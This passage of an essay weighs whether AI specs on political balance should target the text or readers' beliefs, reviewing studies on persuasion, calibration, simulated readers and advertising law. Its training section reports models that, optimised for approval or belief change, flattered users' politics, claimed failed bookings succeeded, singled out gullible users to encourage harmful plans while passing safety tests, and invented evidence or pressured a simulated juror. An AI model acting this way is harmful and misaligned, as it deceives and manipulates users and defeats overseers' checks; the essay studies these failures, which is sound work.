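Extra detail increased the shift by an estimated 3.7 points and more than doubled the odds of a switch. Medium confidence also roughly doubled those odds compared with low confidence, but high confidence had no clear effect on them. People with weaker initial beliefs shifted more.

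It is reasonable for more evidence to move people more. The effect of tone is more worrying for a balanced answer, because hedges alone reduced the average shift by five points. OpenAI's answer on taxes hedges the case against a little more than the case in favour. Its hedges are much milder than "I'm not sure", so any effect is probably smaller. A developer could measure it by swapping "can" and "may" between the two sides.

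In about 10% of trials, people misidentified the AI's side on the comprehension check. In three quarters of those trials, their beliefs moved away from the AI's actual position, compared with 13% of the other trials. Without the check, a researcher might have mistaken many of these misreadings for stubbornness.

Both measures need adapting for a two-sided answer, which doesn't take a side for *a* to represent. A developer could use *a* for the side each reader started on. In the earlier worked example, readers who started at 70% and 30% ended at 79% and 21%. Both would then have a shift of +9 points, which shows that their views hardened, whereas the plain average change is zero. Measuring the shift in log odds instead of percentage points would also make it easier to compare readers who started from different beliefs.

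### Movement towards accuracy

A large shift in readers' beliefs may or may not be an improvement. In Wu and colleagues' factual trials, the AI was always right, so people who moved towards its position also moved towards the truth, and the share on the correct side rose from 63% to 80%. In the opinion trials, agreement with the AI rose almost as much, from 50% to 65%, but this shows only that the messages were persuasive.

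*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) used political statements that were objectively true or false, so it could measure how accurate people's beliefs were. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 1,265 people rated on a five-point scale how far they believed statements about topics such as immigration and inflation. They then saw either three other people's answers, or two people's answers and a message from a bot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Afterward, everyone could revise their rating.

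Proma and colleagues scored each revision by whether it brought the person closer to the correct end of the scale. Ratings moved an average of 0.35 points towards accuracy with the bot and 0.10 points without it. The difference of 0.25 points is about a sixteenth of the scale's full range. People with the bot also chose to follow other participants whose beliefs were more accurate, so testing readers in isolation could miss some of a model's influence.

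The researchers told the bot which statements were true, which a developer can't do for an open question. The bot drew on the news sources it predicted each person would prefer and adapted its style of argument to that person. The experiment had no non-personalised bot for comparison, so it doesn't show that personalisation caused the improvement. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out tailoring to a user's presumed politics unless the user asks for it, so a response can score well on what readers come to believe while breaking a rule about what it says.

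### Grading a text by the reader's forecast

A developer can also train a model by scoring what readers come to believe. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for factual questions in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, aiming to stop a model from stating wrong answers with complete confidence. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts, meaning that the things readers consider 60% likely turn out to be true 60% of the time.

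In their set-up, a user asks for a paragraph on a topic, and the model writes a text z. Later, the user faces a related question x, whose correct answer is y. The user consults the text and forms a forecast p = f(x, z), which gives each possible answer a probability. The function f represents the reader. The text then earns the score

R(p, y) = log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. Training adjusts the model to make the average score as high as possible.

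The logarithm is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the average score is highest only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. Suppose a model thinks a certain company built a bridge, and it is right 60% of the time in cases like this. It could word the claim in several ways, each leading to a different forecast.

| Effect of the text | Reader's forecast | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Average score |
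|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader is nearly certain | 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.85 |
| The reader is fairly confident | 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.78 |
| The reader gets the right idea | 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| The reader learns nothing | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The confident text scores best when the claim is true, but the penalty when the claim is false is so large that the text has by far the worst average. Here the model gets the best average score by conveying its actual level of doubt. But the useless text averages only 0.02 worse, so this score gives a model little incentive to be informative when the evidence is close to even.

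Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small and now very old Meta model, in two stages. They first had it write many paragraphs for the same request, and another model merged these into one that expressed confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared. If nine in ten paragraphs named the same band, the merged one might express 90% confidence in that answer. Training on the merged paragraphs taught the model to express doubt. In the second stage, the model wrote new paragraphs and learned from their scores.

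Paying people to make every forecast would have been too expensive, so the researchers used an AI in place of human readers. It read a paragraph, listed the possible answers in it and gave each one a probability. A model can learn to exploit such an AI reader's mistakes, so the researchers also penalised the model they were training for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The researchers then tested the result on people, using trivia questions. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident readers are and how often they are right.

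| Training | Readers' accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct content | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First stage only | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

People who read text from the model trained for correctness were right about 60% of the time, and they would have shown an error of 0.404 if they had been certain of every answer. The calibrated model's readers were right just as often but were much better at judging when to doubt. The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar material. On biomedical questions, with simulated readers, the calibrated model's error was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for the model rewarded for correct content.

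Applying this method to a balanced answer raises two problems. The score requires a correct answer, so it could cover how much revenue a tax raised but not whether the tax is fair. Band and colleagues also told their readers to ignore what they already knew. That makes sense when testing how well text conveys a model's uncertainty, but it removes the prior beliefs that make two-sided answers hard to weigh evenly. Suppose a text would bring an undecided reader to the right forecast of 60%. Under the log-odds formula, the same text would move a reader who started at 70% to 78%, and one who started at 30% to 39%. A developer who cared about real readers would have to include readers with prior beliefs in f, then decide whether one text could serve them all.

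### Training against a listener

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simpler measure of the reader's response, namely whether a listener accepts or rejects an answer. One model answered 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second model, playing a listener who didn't know the answers, judged how convincing each response sounded. The researchers blanked out the answer itself so that the listener had to rely on tone and detail.

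They then trained models to prefer correct answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that the listener rejected. A correct answer that the listener rejected ranked lower, and a wrong one that the listener accepted ranked lowest. In a test with people, this training cut the number of wrong answers they accepted by 47%, without significantly reducing how many correct ones they accepted.

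The trained models hedged more when they were likely to be wrong, and sounded more authoritative or gave more detail when they were likely to be right. The same features moved beliefs in Wu and colleagues' experiment. A developer can check that the authoritative tone goes with correct answers on trivia but not on political questions, where a model that had learned which tone persuades people could use it for either side.

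Some later work uses the same scoring rule without a stand-in reader. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model states its confidence in its answer, and a proper scoring rule grades that number. An ordinary reward for correctness treats a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike, so it doesn't reward a model for admitting doubt. Grading the stated confidence corrects this. In the terms used here, it is an output target, because a developer can check the result from the responses and an answer key. It can't detect whether a reader takes "60% confident" to mean "yes".

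### Simulated readers

Band and colleagues and the LACIE researchers both trained with simulated readers and then confirmed the results with people. Skipping the human tests would be much cheaper, but whether that is safe depends on what the simulated reader has to do. Band and colleagues' simulated forecasts agreed closely with human ones, but many of their texts stated percentages, which a simulated reader can copy without modeling human psychology well.

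*Can AI Debias the News?* tested simulated readers on a harder task, predicting how partisans react to political text. The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini tone down ten opinion headlines and their short descriptions from MSNBC, a left-leaning US news outlet. In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotive words, such as changing an "attack" on a law to a "criticism" of it. In the second, it could reframe the whole headline, for example by attributing an accusation to critics instead of stating it as fact.

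The first experiment had 176 conservative readers, and the second had 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. For each person in the first experiment and nearly everyone in the second, the researchers had o3-mini play a reader with the same age, gender, race, politics and trust in the media. The table shows how much the rewriting changed the average rating on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Word changes: people | Word changes: simulated | Reframing: people | Reframing: simulated |
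|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against the reader's side | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.16 | −0.48 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.27 | +0.32 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Openness to the perspective | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.19 | +0.26 |

The word changes had no statistically significant effect on people, but the simulated readers responded clearly on every measure. A developer who relied on the simulation would have adopted a change with no detectable effect on people. For reframing, the simulation was about right on trustworthiness and openness, but it overstated the effect on perceived bias threefold and the effect on completeness even more.

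The researchers repeated the simulations with five other OpenAI models, and the word changes had significant effects in all of them. GPT-5, one of the newest, overestimated the effects of reframing the most on three of the four ratings. Three models also predicted that reframing would put liberals off, which did not happen. Later models may do better, but these results give no reason to assume so without checking.

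The simulations were also wrong about who would respond. They predicted that reframing would work better on people who identified strongly with their political side, but among real readers it worked better on those with little trust in the media. Real readers also trusted a headline much more if they had seen the topic in the news, but this made almost no difference to the simulated conservatives in the first experiment. These errors matter because balanced uptake depends on how different readers respond to the same text, and a simulation could get the average right but miss a group that took away only one side.

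Even the human experiments measured only how people rated headlines, not what they believed afterwards. When another group of conservatives compared the original and reframed headlines, they judged 38% of the time that a factual claim had changed, so the ratings may partly reflect different content and not just a fairer tone.

A developer could still use simulated readers to find weak drafts, then test the promising ones on people. To know how far to trust the simulation, it would have to keep running some tests on both simulated readers and people from each side of the dispute, using the kind of text it plans to release.

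### Mouse and keyboard traces

Another way to save money is to infer uptake from what real users do. *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied people writing with a chatbot's help, who can end up publishing details they never properly read. The researchers asked 62 participants, aged 18 to 30, to write an announcement or a post seeking a roommate, using GPT-5.4 and an editing window.

When each draft was finished, software divided it into single pieces of information, such as a meeting time, and wrote a four-option question about each. Participants answered 74% of the 1,187 questions correctly, although some of those answers must have been guesses. If participants guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, they had taken in about 66% of the information.

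The researchers' system, TraceMind, predicts these results from pointer movements, clicks, scrolling, copying and editing. It traces each piece of information through the chat and every version of the draft, and records what the person did near it. Given one piece that the person recognised and one that they missed, it ranks them correctly 81% of the time. Picking out the missed pieces is harder. Averaged over stricter and looser settings, about 49% of the pieces it flagged as missed had been missed, compared with 26% for random flagging.

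Whether people returned to a piece of information or edited it was a better sign of uptake than how long it was on screen. Among pieces that had been on screen for a long time, people recognised an estimated 82% of those they had engaged with most actively and 75% of the rest. Asking people how sure they were also helped to measure uptake, but a third of all wrong answers were given with high confidence. Records of people's activity showed fewer visits and less checking for these answers, so the records could reveal gaps that people were unaware of.

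A chatbot could use a similar system to estimate whether users take in less of the side that comes second. It is encouraging that the earlier webcam study found that mouse movements followed people's gaze in longer answers. But someone who only reads an answer about taxes makes no edits and may do little more than scroll a few times. Mei and colleagues also did not test two-sided text, and they measured only recognition immediately after the task. Traces might help to estimate a and part of c in the formula, but they can't show how much weight a reader gave an argument or what the reader ended up believing.

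### Advertising law and the net impression

Long before chatbots existed, regulators had to decide how to judge a text by its effect on an audience. In US advertising law, the Federal Trade Commission looks at an advertisement's "net impression", or what the whole advertisement conveys to a reasonable consumer. An advertisement can therefore be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true.

The food company Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk. That was accurate, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The Federal Trade Commission concluded that the advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as the milk, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 1992. A summary of a dispute can mislead in the same way if each sentence is accurate but the sentences together wrongly suggest that two sides have equal support.

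When the implied message is disputed, the parties often use a copy test. Researchers show the advertisement to people from its target audience and ask what it said or suggested, usually starting with open questions to avoid suggesting answers. A control group sees a version without the disputed element. If 40% of the first group and 15% of the second report the false claim, the disputed element accounts for about 25 percentage points. Under the law, it is enough that a significant minority of people are misled.

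A copy test measures what people think an advertisement claims, not whether they believe it. A viewer can report that Kraft promised as much calcium as milk without believing it. This makes the test an attractive compromise for a developer, who could ask readers how strong the evidence on each side is according to the answer, and compare their replies with what the text supports, without asking for their own opinion on the tax. The Commission doesn't need a copy test when the implied claim is clear from the advertisement. In the Kraft case, the court accepted the Commission's own reading without a consumer survey.

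### Fair balance in drug advertising

US rules on prescription drug advertising mostly regulate the text itself. They require a "fair balance" between information about a drug's benefits and information about its side effects and who should not take it. The risks must be about as prominent and readable as the benefits, so listing every risk in tiny print isn't enough. Regulators consider features such as type size, layout, headlines and contrast.

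The rules for prescription drug advertising resemble OpenAI's ban on selective emphasis but are more specific about presentation. They also show how evidence about audiences can shape a standard for text. A 2023 Food and Drug Administration rule requires television advertisements to show the main risks as on-screen text while a voice reads them out, and bans sounds or images likely to interfere with comprehension. The agency relied partly on research showing that people take in risk information better when they see and hear it together. Its staff can check an advertisement against the rule without testing every viewer.

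A developer could do the same with the findings on reading order or hedging. It would test many readers once, write a rule about layout or wording, and check later answers against it. The rule would need new tests whenever the format changed, because evidence from short written answers may not apply to long reports or spoken answers.

### Patient decision aids

The closest precedent for balanced uptake is the patient decision aid, a leaflet, video or website that explains a patient's options, such as surgery or monitoring for a slow-growing cancer, when no single treatment is best for everyone. Under the International Patient Decision Aid Standards, which researchers and clinicians began to develop in 2003, an aid should describe the good and bad features of each option in equal detail.

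A 2013 review for the standards, led by the psychologist Purva Abhyankar, defined balance more broadly. The presentation has to be complete and unbiased in both content and format, and it has to let people process the information without bias. An aid that described both treatments fairly but led most patients to overlook one of them would not meet the second requirement.

Developers of patient decision aids have often checked balance by asking patients whether the material seemed slanted, which measures only their opinion of it. But trials of the aids also test what patients know, whether they can estimate the chances of benefit and harm, and whether their choice fits what they say matters to them. A 2024 Cochrane review of 209 studies found that patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than those who received usual care.

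None of these measures requires the researchers to decide which treatment a patient should choose. A developer could similarly test whether readers of an answer about the wealth tax know roughly how much revenue it might raise and how many people might leave, and whether their final view fits the priorities they stated at the start. Someone who cares most about public services and someone who cares most about investment could then reach opposite conclusions and both pass. But medical trials have an advantage, because patients usually want to make a good choice and have a reason to read about every option. A person who asks a chatbot about taxes may only want support for an opinion they already hold.

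## Whether a spec should target the text or the reader's beliefs

Standards for patient decision aids cover the leaflet itself, and researchers also test what patients learn from it. AI developers have so far written nearly all their rules on balance as output targets, which anyone can check by reading the response alone. A developer could add a belief target and judge its models by what users understand or believe afterwards. Whether that would be wise depends partly on the question. People disagree about raising taxes on the wealthy because of values as well as facts, but whether vaccines cause autism is a factual question, and the evidence strongly shows that they don't.

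### The argument for a belief target

The argument has three premises:

1. Developers want balanced answers because of their effect on readers.
2. Balanced text can affect readers unequally, for reasons unrelated to the merits.
3. A developer who can foresee an unequal effect and ignores it has missed the aim.

If these claims are true, a developer who examines only the text does not find out what readers come to believe after reading it.

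OpenAI's explanations of its rules support the idea that balance is for the reader's benefit. When it introduced the heading "Seek the truth together", OpenAI wrote that its models should empower users to make their own best decisions. Newsroom America reports that in the October 2026 revision, facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An answer that leaves a reader unaware of half the dispute doesn't do this, even if it gives both sides equal space. But both statements are about what people are able to do and don't mention what opinions they should end up with, so they support a target for understanding better than a target for agreement.

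A rival view is that developers owe balance to each side as a form of fair treatment, whatever its effects on readers. A debate moderator gives two candidates the same time, and doesn't give one extra minutes for failing to persuade the audience. On this view, supporters and opponents of a wealth tax are both entitled to have their case put properly. A developer that does this has met its duty, even if every reader then takes the same side.

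The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality that bear on this disagreement. Procedural neutrality concerns how a decision is made, neutrality of aim concerns what an institution tries to promote, and neutrality of effect concerns which views gain or lose followers as a result. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on conflicting ideals in responsible AI, reports that Rawls thought neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible", because institutions such as schools inevitably tilt the social climate.

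Rawls was writing about the institutions of a whole society. The argument shows that no developer can promise to leave every side's support unchanged, but a developer who has measured a particular tilt and could easily remove it should still do so. Suppose the text of the taxes answer treats both sides equally well in two layouts, but tests show that half of readers miss the case against in one of them. A developer who cared about readers at all would choose the other layout.

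A spec can't target only the reader's beliefs either. If a model left out the case against the tax because its users already knew it, their beliefs might be no worse, but opponents of the tax could fairly complain about the answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests that balance also serves to keep the trust of people on both sides. A developer could lose that trust if its model's answers were unfair, or if it got a reputation for managing what people think.

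### When a balanced explanation moves people one way

The experiments on attention and memory reasonably support the premise that equal text can have unequal effects, though fewer of them measured readers' final beliefs. *Understanding Tax Policy* (Stantcheva, 2021) provides a direct example. People in representative US samples watched one of three instructional videos about income or estate taxes. One explained who gains and loses from the tax, one explained its economic costs, and one explained both and the trade-off between them.

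The video on winners and losers increased support for more progressive taxes, which take a larger share from the rich. The video on economic costs had no effect. The video that covered both still increased support.

A developer who defined balance as no net shift would call this a failure, perhaps wrongly. Viewers may have understood the costs and thought the policy was still worth it, or they may have given the costs little attention. The change in support doesn't show which. Stantcheva's survey results favour the first explanation. People who saw inequality as a serious problem tended to support progressive taxes even if they thought such taxes would hurt the economy. The gap between the parties also came mainly from views of fairness and government, and much less from beliefs about economic costs.

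So an unequal effect supports the argument only if it is caused by something unrelated to the merits, such as which side came first. Showing that takes an experiment that varies the suspected cause while keeping each side's arguments the same.

### What a developer can foresee

A developer can't be blamed for ignoring an effect it couldn't predict, and it is difficult to predict from a text how a reader's beliefs will change. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) collected 1,035 conversations between people and AI systems and asked language models to predict how far each person's belief had moved. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the real shifts, so they explained roughly 9% to 25% of the variation, and they were systematically miscalibrated.

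Once a developer has tested readers and found a tilt, the premise is much harder to reject. If ten million people asked about a wealth tax and the order of the paragraphs raised support by two percentage points, no reader would notice the tilt, but 200,000 more people would favour the tax for no good reason. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. A tilt from paragraph order serves nobody's agenda, but that defence gets weaker if the company knows about the tilt and keeps it.

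Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a developer should care about how answers affect readers. It could act on that by testing readers and then improving its rules for the text. The case for a belief target also depends on the claim that judging a model by users' beliefs works better than improving those rules and does no greater harm. Most of the serious objections are to this claim.

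### The argument for an output target

Anyone with a copy of the taxes answer can check whether it makes both cases. If a user complains about a particular sentence, a journalist or regulator can verify the complaint in minutes. A belief test's result depends on whom the developer recruited, what it asked them and how long it waited, so an outsider who doubted it would have to repeat the experiment.

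A developer can also examine outputs before releasing a model. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, give this as a reason to look at a model's behaviour as well as its consequences. They define process harm as a model trying to bypass someone's reasoning, for instance by misrepresenting information, which is wrong even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to, which leaves out many failed attempts.

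The text is much better evidence of process harm than of outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read information cards. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive people in another. How often the model used such tactics did not consistently predict its success in changing beliefs or behaviour. *The Hidden Puppet Master* likewise found that methods for detecting manipulative tactics did not track how far beliefs moved. A clean audit of the text is therefore good evidence that a model treated its readers properly, but weak evidence of how it affected them.

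Another advantage is that one rule can serve every reader. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this uniform neutrality and define it as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the model's output, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about the user. A socialist and a libertarian who ask about a wealth tax should get much the same answer. They can compare their answers, and the developer doesn't have to guess anyone's politics.

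A spec that targets the text also leaves the conclusion to the user. If someone who supports a tax reads a fair account of capital flight and still wants the tax, that may reflect their priorities, and the developer has nothing to correct.

### Approximating neutrality

Rules about text also involve value judgements. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, because neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, a moderate position is still a position, and saying nothing favours whichever side is stronger. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. They propose eight techniques for approximating it and judge each by its usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for the user's agency. The table applies the techniques to the taxes question.

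| Approximation | What a user who asks about taxing the wealthy would get | Where Fisher and colleagues find it lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Usefulness, agency |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as the current top rate | Clarity, agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | A possibly one-sided answer with its bias labelled | Safety, fairness |
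| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | Agency |
| Reflective neutrality | A model that shares the user's leanings | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | A model with a published description of its overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

OpenAI's answer on taxes is close to reasonable pluralism, combined with uniform neutrality by default. Fisher and colleagues warn that listing every view can overload readers and make weak positions look as credible as strong ones. Avoidance has a subtler problem, because a reader may take a plain statement of the current tax rate as an endorsement of it. Fisher and colleagues also tested the approach on nine language models with 7,314 political queries. According to *Embracing Contradiction*, refusals in that test scored 100% for safety but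 poorly for usefulness.

All eight definitions concern what models produce. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully evaluate whether consequences or intentions are neutral, because outcomes are uncertain and nobody can be sure of a decision-maker's motives. Reader experiments reduce the uncertainty about particular effects, such as that of paragraph order, but developers can't learn from them what a model does to a country's politics over ten years.

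### Who decides what people should believe

A spec that targets readers' beliefs needs a standard for judging them, and somebody has to set it. Factual claims have such a standard, but the fairness of a tax does not. In Stantcheva's survey, 38% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats thought that people with high incomes paid more than their fair share of tax, and a developer has no standard for marking either group as wrong.

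Defenders of belief targets can reply that the developer should score only readers' beliefs about facts. That is reasonable for a claim such as how much a tax raises, but somebody still has to choose which facts to test. A test with ten questions about public services and one about investment would reward answers that taught readers mostly about public services. The developer could reduce this problem by having supporters and opponents each nominate half the questions.

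A spec that targets the text also requires someone to decide which views are significant enough to include, but abuse is easier to detect than with a spec that targets readers' beliefs. A government that wanted people to believe something about taxes could press a developer to adopt a standard for readers' beliefs that suited it, and a model trained towards that standard might shift those beliefs through many small choices of emphasis. If the developer instead dropped one side's case from the model's answers, anyone could see that it was missing.

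### Correcting for the reader's bias

Because readers differ, a developer who wanted each one to end with a fair view might have to give them different answers. In the earlier worked example, a reader who starts at 70% and gives opposing arguments half the weight they deserve ends at 79% after a balanced answer. To keep this reader at 70%, the model would have to make the case against twice as strong as the case for. For the reader who starts at 30%, it would have to do the reverse. Two people who asked the same question would then get answers that leaned in opposite directions, each away from what its reader already believed.

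Wrongly guessing that a reader is biased would do damage. If the reader at 70% weighs everything fairly, the answer written to correct for bias would move them to 46%, from supporting the tax to narrowly opposing it.

This correction is the opposite of reflective neutrality, in which users get a model that shares their political leanings. Both depend on a guess about the user's politics. OpenAI's rules against unrequested tailoring and selective emphasis count against both, even when the emphasis is meant as a correction.

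OpenAI addressed a closely related problem in the October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The company rejects models that follow instructions only literally or seek immediate approval. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. Under the spec, GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think further. It can raise these points and help the user reflect, but it must not act as though the user has already made the choice it expects.

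OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this, but it shouldn't quietly decide for the user not to send it. Mowshowitz thinks the general position is that the AI should warn people about a mistake but let them make it.

Applied to political beliefs, the passage allows a model to use a prediction as a reason to offer information. If a supporter of the wealth tax seems not to have considered capital flight, the model can bring it up. But it shouldn't shape the answer to turn the person against the tax because it predicts that a well-informed version of them would oppose it. A belief target comes close to requiring this when its standard is the view a user would hold after ideal reflection.

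Teachers tailor their lessons by spending more time on whatever a pupil has misunderstood, and few people call that manipulation. But the pupil can see what the teacher is doing and usually knows why. A chatbot user could have the same arrangement by asking for it, for example by saying that they support a tax and want to hear what they may be underrating. Many improvements, such as stating how strong the evidence is, need no tailoring and can go to everyone.

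### What models learn when belief change is the goal

The gravest objection concerns training. A model that earns a reward for changing beliefs may find that dishonest methods work too.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. For part of the research, they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change a person's belief. The persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model selected the one with the largest predicted effect.

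Among the open-source models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The instructions given to models showed the same trade-off. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight instructions, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a basic request to be persuasive. But when one version of GPT-4o received this instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI with all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate. The averages across everything they tested were 9.4 points and 16.0%.

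Models persuaded people by making many claims, and the settings that produced more claims also tended to produce a higher share of errors. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since a model that the researchers told to use invented information became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Personalisation added less than half a point on average, so tailoring answers to each reader may bring a developer little benefit for the risk it carries.

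In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which rewarded approval instead of belief. In conversations about politics, the model inferred a user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly with it, however extreme it was. The model also learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded.

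The researchers simulated therapy sessions in which only some users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% were, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A developer who checked average behaviour could easily have missed this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual. Adding safety training did little to reduce the behaviour, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

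The users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real people rewarding such behaviour may be enough, and they don't claim that most would.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested a reward for belief change directly. Their models played prosecutors in real criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court and tried to convince a simulated juror to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to spot. After three rounds of argument, the model's reward was essentially

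reward = juror's final belief in guilt − juror's initial belief

with a small bonus for using the right format. For a stubborn juror, who began with a 10% belief in guilt, training increased the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 in the smaller of the two main models. It also increased the number of invented claims from about one per case to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressing the juror to change their belief, rose by more than 25%. The inventions also increased when the models were selling houses or giving nutrition advice, which they had not trained on.

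Some of the false claims were not deliberate. The models got worse at recognising them as training went on. But teaching the models to recognise them with near-perfect accuracy barely changed how often they used misaligned strategies. Explaining in the prompt which strategies were acceptable helped at first, but the effect faded with training. In some cases the model's reasoning identified a strategy as forbidden, and the model used it anyway.

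Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each misaligned strategy worked better. The next table compares the trained models with their starting points.

| Training with a penalty | Change in misaligned strategies | Change in how far the juror's belief moved |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | −57% | +27% |
| Larger model | −55% | +26% |
| Smaller model, after learning from honest examples | −72% | +31% |
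| Larger model, after learning from honest examples | −61% | +49% |

The honest examples came from GPT-5.4-mini. The penalties reduced coercion more than they reduced distortion of the evidence, and they left the models much less persuasive than unrestricted training did. One Qwen model both played the juror and identified the misaligned strategies, so its blind spots could have affected both results. Even so, the most successful version of a belief reward depended on rules about the text.

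### How far the manipulation objection reaches

None of these experiments used a belief target that a careful developer would choose. Hackenburg and colleagues and Wei and colleagues rewarded movement towards an assigned position, whether or not it was true, and Williams and colleagues rewarded approval. On vaccines and autism, a developer could instead reward accurate beliefs, as researchers did for trivia in work on linguistic calibration. A model would then get no reward for convincing people of something false.

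A model scored on readers' beliefs could still gain by convincing them of something true in a bad way. Suppose a parent is 60% sure that vaccines cause autism, and the evidence against this should lower the log odds by 4. A parent who weighed the evidence fairly would end at about 3%, but one who gave it half weight would end at 17%. To close the gap, a model could describe another large study or invent a story about a child who died unvaccinated. If both brought the parent to 3%, the belief target would score them equally. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the invented story causes process harm even though the final belief is correct.

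On a question about taxes, rewarding accuracy helps only with the factual part. A developer who also rewarded a pattern of opinion, such as no net shift, would again be choosing how readers' opinions should move.

A more modest proposal is to measure beliefs but never train on them. This removes the most direct incentive, though selection can have similar effects. The predictor in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment only selected among finished replies, without changing the persuading model, and accuracy still fell. A developer who compared thousands of drafts by their effect on readers would be doing much the same thing. Comparing two or three layouts of identical arguments is far safer, because no version contains a new falsehood to select.

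### Rules for the text, tested on readers

One compromise is to use research on audiences to write rules for the text, as regulators did for drug advertisements. Readers' beliefs would affect which rules the developer wrote, but no individual answer would depend on a prediction about its reader. The short balanced format in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* could become such a rule, although that study tested it for approval, not understanding.

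A developer could test whether pairing the arguments by issue improves the taxes answer, and whether readers understand the evidence better if the vaccine answer opens with "no".

Such rules have to work for people in general, so they can't remove the bias of a particular reader who discounts the other side. Before running the test, the developer also has to decide which result counts as better. If it waits, it may pick whichever measure favours the layout it already uses.

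### Targets for understanding

A developer could also set a goal for what readers understand, without trying to influence what they agree with. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to state a position in terms that its supporters would endorse. The same test could apply to readers. After reading the answer on taxes, supporters and opponents of the tax should each be able to give the other side's case in a way that side would accept.

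Testing whether readers can explain the arguments avoids much of the trouble over values, because nobody has to decide whether the tax is fair. It also weakens the incentive to manipulate, because pressuring readers into saying they agree doesn't help them explain an argument. If their explanations are checked against sources, an invented statistic would count as an error.

Suppose a developer wanted readers to remember at least 70% as many arguments from the other side as from their own. In the German essay experiment, alternating the sides would have met this goal, but mostly because students used fewer of their own side's arguments. The developer would also need to set a minimum number of arguments for readers to remember from each side. Otherwise, it could meet the goal by making readers forget their own side's arguments.

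Equal understanding of both sides would also be the wrong goal for vaccines, because one side has almost no evidence behind it. Readers should know what the studies found and why the supposed link doesn't hold up, which may include why it once seemed plausible to some people. So even a spec that targets understanding requires a judgement about how strong the evidence is.

### Checks that the user can see

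A model could offer help openly instead of secretly adjusting its answer. After the taxes answer, it could invite the user to give the best argument for the side they find less convincing, then point out what they missed. It could also offer to present the two cases in the opposite order. After the vaccine answer, it could ask what worries the user most and go through the evidence on that point.

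This fits the Model Spec passage well because the model raises something to think about and the user decides whether to pursue it. The model can make every user the same offer, and an auditor can find that offer in the text.

People can decline the quiz, though, and those who most need it may be the least interested. In the ChatGPT experiment described earlier, only about one in four people clicked on any source link, which takes less effort than a quiz. Making the quiz compulsory would reach more people, but many would find it patronising, and some would look for another chatbot.

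### The two questions compared

The table shows what each kind of target would require of an answer.

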